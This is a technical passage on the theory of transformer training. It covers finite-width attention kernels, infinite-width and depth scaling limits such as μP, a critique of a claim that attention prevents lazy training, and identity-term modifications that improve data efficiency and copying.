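A network needs several heads to benefit much. With one head per layer there is only one path, and $U$ is a single number that rescales the kernel, which has the same effect on the average prediction as changing the ridge. With two paths, $U$ can do more. Suppose it has 1 on the diagonal and $-1$ off it. The four terms then combine into

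$$\big(\xi^1(x)-\xi^2(x)\big)\cdot\big(\xi^1(x')-\xi^2(x')\big),$$

up to a constant factor. The network works with the difference between the two paths, so any noise that both have picked up cancels. The infinite-width kernel adds the two paths' similarities and counts that noise twice.

Tiberi and colleagues designed a task that shows both effects. Each sequence has 30 tokens and switches between two hidden states, with a probability of 0.3 per step in one class and 0.7 in the other. The network sees noisy vectors that depend on the state and has to identify the class. It has two layers with two heads each, which gives four paths that each pass through one head per layer. The first head in each layer is set by hand, and the other heads are random. The hand-set head in the first layer attends to neighbouring tokens in the same state, and the one in the second layer averages over all positions.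 Together they count how often the state stays the same. With 100 training examples, the path through these two heads alone classifies about 94 percent of test sequences correctly, while each of the other three paths alone performs at chance.

At infinite width, the network with all four paths did worse than the good path alone, because two of the others were harmful and the kernel could not reduce their weight. At width 10, training almost removed the harmful paths, and accuracy was considerably higher than at infinite width. The fourth path was useless alone but improved the result when combined with the good one. Training gave these two paths strongly anticorrelated weights, as in the subtraction above, and this mattered more when Tiberi and colleagues increased the noise. By width 1,000, $U$ was again close to the identity.

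The heads in this experiment were chosen to demonstrate the mechanism, so the result does not show how much the mechanism matters in ordinary transformers. In a second test, the network was given two labelled pictures from different classes and had to decide which of them a third picture matched. It had 16 paths and was trained on 600 examples from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The narrow network again did better than the infinite-width kernel, both on new kinds of characters and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures not used in training. Most of the learned correlations were between paths that share a first-layer head, and two of the four first-layer heads dominated.

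The queries and keys in this test came from a network that Tiberi and colleagues had trained by gradient descent on 528,000 examples, so both the narrow network and the infinite-width kernel used learned attention. The gap between them measures the benefit of learning the value weights once attention is good.

The theory also helped to shrink the network trained by gradient descent. Tiberi and colleagues scored each of its eight heads by adding up $|U_{\pi\pi'}|$ over all pairs of paths through that head. They then removed the lowest-scoring heads without retraining, with these accuracies in percent:

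| Heads removed | Omniglot, new classes | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.8 | 86.6 |
| 1 | 81.8 | 88.2 |
| 2 | 80.2 | 88.9 |
| 3 | 71.6 | 82.3 |

Removing two heads cut the number of parameters by a quarter and lowered performance on Omniglot by 3.6 points. Although the scores came from the Bayesian theory with 600 examples, they identified heads that could be removed from a fully trained network with little loss.

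Tiberi and colleagues' theory makes several simplifications, the most important of which is treating queries and keys as given. In the experiments with frozen weights, retrieval depended on training the vectors that the queries and keys acted on. The theory's model excludes this kind of learning, both because the queries and keys are given and because each layer computes its attention weights from the original input instead of the output of the layer below. The model also has no MLPs or skip connections.

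### Infinite width without a fixed kernel

Features can also keep learning when the dataset is fixed and the width is infinite, if we scale the network differently. A network with one hidden layer is enough to see this. Write its output as

$$f(x)=D^{-a}\sum_{j=1}^{D}v_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x).$$

A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ moves each $w_j$ by about $\eta D^{-a}$. The $D$ resulting changes in the output have the same sign, so they add up to about $D\cdot D^{-a}\cdot\eta D^{-a}=\eta D^{1-2a}$. For the output to change by a moderate amount at any width, $\eta$ must grow like $D^{2a-1}$. Each $w_j$ then moves by about $D^{a-1}$.

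With $a=1/2$, which gives the neural tangent kernel, this movement is 0.01 at a width of 10,000 and tends to zero as the width goes to infinity. With $a=1$, it is of order 1 at every width. Extending the second choice to all the layers of a deep network gives the *maximal update parameterisation*, or μP.

Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, derived the limits of whole transformers under the second kind of scaling. They use dynamical mean field theory, a method from statistical physics that follows averages over neurons instead of individual weights, and keep the batch size and number of training steps fixed as the network grows. The similarities between the network's features become deterministic, as in the frozen case, but they change at every step in response to the data. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026)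 makes the same distinction between lazy training and feature learning for transformers with many layers and heads. Davidovich and Ringel's conditional $T^2$ limit on computation also covers feature learning.

What training adds depends on which dimension grows. Bordelon and colleagues show that when the head size $d_{head}$ goes to infinity and the number of heads stays fixed, gradient descent has a stable limit only if we divide the attention scores by $d_{head}$ rather than by its square root. In a frozen network, this scaling sends the scores to zero, so attention reduces to average pooling. Training makes the scores nonzero because each gradient step moves queries and keys in related directions.

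However, all the heads start from the same uniform attention and receive the same updates, so they learn the same attention pattern and the multi-head layer does no more than a single head could. In a vision transformer trained for 2,500 steps on CIFAR-5M, a collection of several million small images, the variance of the scores between heads fell like $1/d_{head}^2$ as the head dimension $d_{head}$ grew. With the usual division by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$, the variance did not fall.

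If the head size stays fixed and the number of heads grows, the heads remain different from one another throughout training. Each head evolves randomly, but the rest of the network depends only on averages over heads, which become deterministic. The distribution of the heads changes as the network learns, unlike in a frozen network.

Bordelon and colleagues tested this limit with two-layer vision transformers that had between 16 and 2,048 heads of size 4. More heads generally gave a lower test loss. They approximated the limit by averaging their widest networks. Early in training, the squared distance from the limit fell like $1/H$ as the number of heads $H$ grew, but after more training it fell more slowly with $H$. The theory is therefore least reliable for long training runs, where its assumption of a fixed number of steps is also least realistic.

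In a deep network, the scaling that suits frozen inner weights conflicts with the scaling that suits training them. Suppose we multiply the output of each attention and MLP block by $L^{-p}$ before adding it to the skip connection, with $p$ between 1/2 and 1. At initialisation, the $L$ random contributions have a total variance of about $L\cdot L^{-2p}$. This is of order 1 for $p=1/2$, the scaling that Noci and colleagues used to counter rank collapse. For $p=1$ it is only $1/L$, so in the limit the random blocks contribute nothing and a frozen network passes on little more than its embeddings.

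For training, however, $p=1$ is the better choice, because the weights inside the blocks keep moving at any depth and the network can learn where to attend. At $p=1/2$, the query and key weights move by only about $1/\sqrt L$, so every attention block keeps its initial weights as $L\to\infty$. The features still change, because many tiny contributions add up. If the head size also goes to infinity with scores divided by $d_{head}$, attention remains average pooling throughout training.

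Bordelon and colleagues also trained small language models on web text for 10,000 steps, scaling up from a base model with 4 layers and 8 heads of size 8. Adding heads lowered the loss with either scaling of the attention scores. Making the heads larger helped much more with the square-root scaling than with the other, which fits the prediction that the other scaling makes heads alike. Adding layers helped little, even at $p=1$. These runs used the Adam optimiser, for which the theory gives only rough scaling arguments.

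*Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of depth on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. It calls a layer lazy if, in the limit, the layer responds to a weight update as its linear approximation would. Take a block that multiplies its input by two matrices. When both matrices change, the linear part of the response has size $1/L$ and the part that involves both changes has size $L^{p-2}$. The ratio of the second part to the first, $L^{p-1}$, shrinks like $1/\sqrt L$ at $p=1/2$ and stays constant only at $p=1$. A deep transformer can therefore become partly lazy even when it is scaled correctly with width.

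They tested three scalings on models of about the same size but different shapes, with these validation losses:

| Block scaling | Width 1,984, 32 layers | Width 832, 179 layers |
|---|---|---|
| μP, no adjustment for depth | 2.302 | 2.386 |
| $p=1/2$ | 2.326 | 2.417 |
| $p=1$ | 2.286 | 2.330 |

Dey and colleagues estimate that $p=1$ saves 11.8 percent of the training compute in the first shape and 34.4 percent in the second, compared with μP. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from avoiding laziness, because they tuned the learning rate on two-layer models and reused it for the deeper ones, and $p=1$ was the only scaling whose best learning rate stayed the same across depths. They attribute the gap between $p=1$ and μP mainly to the reused learning rate not being the best one for deeper μP models.

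*Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) gives cleaner evidence because it compares the best loss over a range of learning rates. With the Scion optimiser and exponents $p=0$, $1/2$ and $1$, the loss fell systematically with depth only at $p=1$.

### Does attention prevent lazy training?

In *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026) make the stronger claim that attention itself keeps a network away from its neural tangent kernel at any width we could build. If so, the scaling is almost irrelevant in practice.

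Minoza and colleagues use an attention layer that, unlike a transformer's, has no softmax and no trainable weights. It replaces $X$, the matrix whose rows are all the training images, with $XX^\top X$, so each image becomes a sum of all the training images, weighted by their inner products with it. They then rescale each row to length 1, feed the result into a ReLU network with one hidden layer of width $m$, and train its hidden weights.

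The argument starts from the Gram matrix $G=XX^\top$. Attention turns it into $G^3$, which cubes its condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of its largest to its smallest positive eigenvalue. That ratio is about 1,200 for MNIST's handwritten digits and 8,700 for CIFAR-10. The argument's conclusion is that the width must be at least of order $\kappa^6n\log n$, which is over $10^{24}$ for MNIST and $10^{29}$ for CIFAR-10.

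This doesn't contradict the limit theorems. Since the attention layer is fixed, the trained part is an ordinary ReLU network with transformed inputs, and Minoza and colleagues prove that its tangent kernel converges as $m$ grows. The claim concerns only how fast it converges, and the proof doesn't establish the rate. The proof gives an upper bound on the kernel's error, which can show that a certain width is enough but not that a smaller one fails. It also requires the error to be smaller than the smallest positive eigenvalue. That is stricter than necessary with a ridge, because the fit suppresses components whose eigenvalues are far below the ridge.

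Individual kernel values are accurate at ordinary widths. After the rescaling, each value is an average of $m$ independent terms, each with a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so at $m=4{,}096$ the typical error is at most 0.008. Minoza and colleagues also measured the angle between the finite-width and infinite-width kernel matrices and found that it shrank as the width increased.

Their main measurement is the distance between the predictions of the trained network and those of the infinite-width kernel:

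| | $m=16$ | $m=1{,}024$ | $m=4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU network | 45.1 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| MNIST, with attention | 10.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU network | 246.2 | 101.7 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10, with attention | 3.7 | 10.4 | 12.6 |

With attention, the distance grows with width, but on CIFAR-10 the attention network is still closer to its kernel than the plain network is at every width in the table. The plain network, unlike the attention network, is supposed to converge to its kernel, yet on MNIST its distance fell by only 13 percent while the width grew 256-fold. Something other than limited width must account for much of these distances. The training procedure may be one cause, since the networks were trained with Adam and, for ten classes, a cross-entropy loss, whereas the kernel predictor is a ridge regression on squared error.

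Minoza and colleagues also tried softmax attention over the training set, but it gave almost equal weight to every image. All the inputs to the ReLU network then pointed in the same direction, so the test could not show whether softmax attention allows convergence. They cite the non-Gaussian limit of Sakai and colleagues as support, but that result is about untrained random networks with a fixed number of heads.

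Based on this claim, they warn that methods for tracing a prediction back to training examples may be unreliable for attention. When they slightly perturbed the most influential MNIST images, 28.9 percent switched between helping and harming predictions, compared with 3.3 percent for the plain network. But in this design, changing the training images changes the features of every input. Attention in a standard transformer covers only the tokens of one input, so the comparison may not apply there.

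Other evidence suggests that networks without attention can train lazily at practical widths. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers of increasing width from a standard initialisation. Feature learning faded at widths less than a tenth of those of typical large language models. The $a=1/2$ calculation predicts this fading, but the width at which it begins will depend on the task and the learning rate. We therefore cannot infer from width alone whether a transformer is lazy.

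### A lesson from the kernel for trained transformers

Studying the fixed kernel can still suggest useful changes to networks whose inner weights are trained. The proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues for template tasks depends on the template matrix $N$, the table of kernel values between templates filled with disjoint sets of symbols. If two templates have nearly the same row in this table, the readout needs a lot of data to tell them apart. Since the transformer's kernel distinguishes templates only weakly, they looked for a change to the architecture that would make repeated symbols easier to detect.

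They replaced the product $W_KW_Q^\top$ in each head with $W_KW_Q^\top+aI$, where $a$ is one extra trainable number. This adds $a\,z_i\cdot z_j$ to the score between positions $i$ and $j$. When $a$ is positive, equal tokens attend more strongly to each other, whichever symbol they share.

This change would hardly help in the theorem's one-layer network, because only # supplies a query. The experiments trained all the weights of transformers with two or four layers, in which ordinary symbols can attend to one another before the last position uses the result. The change came from analyzing the kernel, but the theorem does not cover the networks that benefited from it.

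On several tasks, the identity terms reduced the number of examples needed by about a factor of ten. These tasks included predicting which of two values a short program prints when its variable names never occurred in training, and deciding whether the first symbol of a string also makes up the majority of the rest.

Ordinary training can apparently find a similar solution. A pretrained GPT-2 learned the $\alpha\beta\alpha$ task better than a randomly initialised one, and in some of its heads the query-key product had a strong diagonal, as if a multiple of the identity had been added. Fu and colleagues had seen the same pattern in BERT. Boix-Adserà and colleagues suggest that these diagonals may explain the advantage of pretraining, but they did not test this by removing the diagonals.

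Copying a symbol requires a different change. In the simplest version, the input is a single symbol and the correct output is that symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues analysed an attention layer that uses the same embedding vectors $e_v$ for input and output. Attention has only one token to average over, so the score for output $t$ on input $x$ is $e_x^\top M e_t$, where $M$ is the sum of $W_VW_O^\top$ over the heads.

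Training on a symbol $A$ adds roughly a multiple of $e_Ae_A^\top$ to $M$. For a symbol $B$ that never occurs in training, this raises the correct score by a multiple of $(e_A\cdot e_B)^2$. With random embeddings of length 1, that square averages $1/d_{emb}$, or about 0.002 at a dimension of 512, so training on $A$ does almost nothing to help the network copy $B$. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that if the training loss falls at a bounded rate at the start, the rate of change of the loss on unseen symbols tends to zero as $d_{emb}$ grows.

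Adding $bI$ to $W_VW_O^\top$ in each head solves the problem. The new term adds $b\,e_x\cdot e_t$ to the score, which for $t=x$ is the same positive multiple of $b$ for every symbol, so increasing $b$ to copy the training symbols better also improves copying for all the others. With this one extra parameter per head, the loss on unseen symbols falls, for suitable learning rates, at a rate that does not vanish in the limit. In longer inputs, the term copies whichever tokens the head attends to, while an ordinary skip connection copies only the token at the same position.

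Both copying theorems describe networks whose inner weights are trained, not the fixed kernel, and they cover only the first instant of training. Experiments suggest that the conclusions hold later in training, since standard transformers got worse at copying new symbols as the embedding dimension grew and those with the extra parameter succeeded. Freezing the inner weights would not have helped, because when the readout has separate weights for each output symbol, the weights for an unseen symbol are never trained on an example where that symbol is the correct answer.

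Finally, Boix-Adserà and colleagues added both identity terms to GPT-2 and trained it from scratch on Wikipedia text for 20 epochs. The change added 288 parameters to a model with 117 million. Perplexity fell from 64.00 to 60.46 on WikiText-2 (5.5 percent) and from 16.83 to 16.40 on WikiText-103 (2.6 percent). They report no error bars, so we should treat the smaller difference with some caution. WikiText-103 contains about fifty times as much text as WikiText-2, so we would expect a smaller gain there if the identity terms mainly reduce the amount of training data the model needs.
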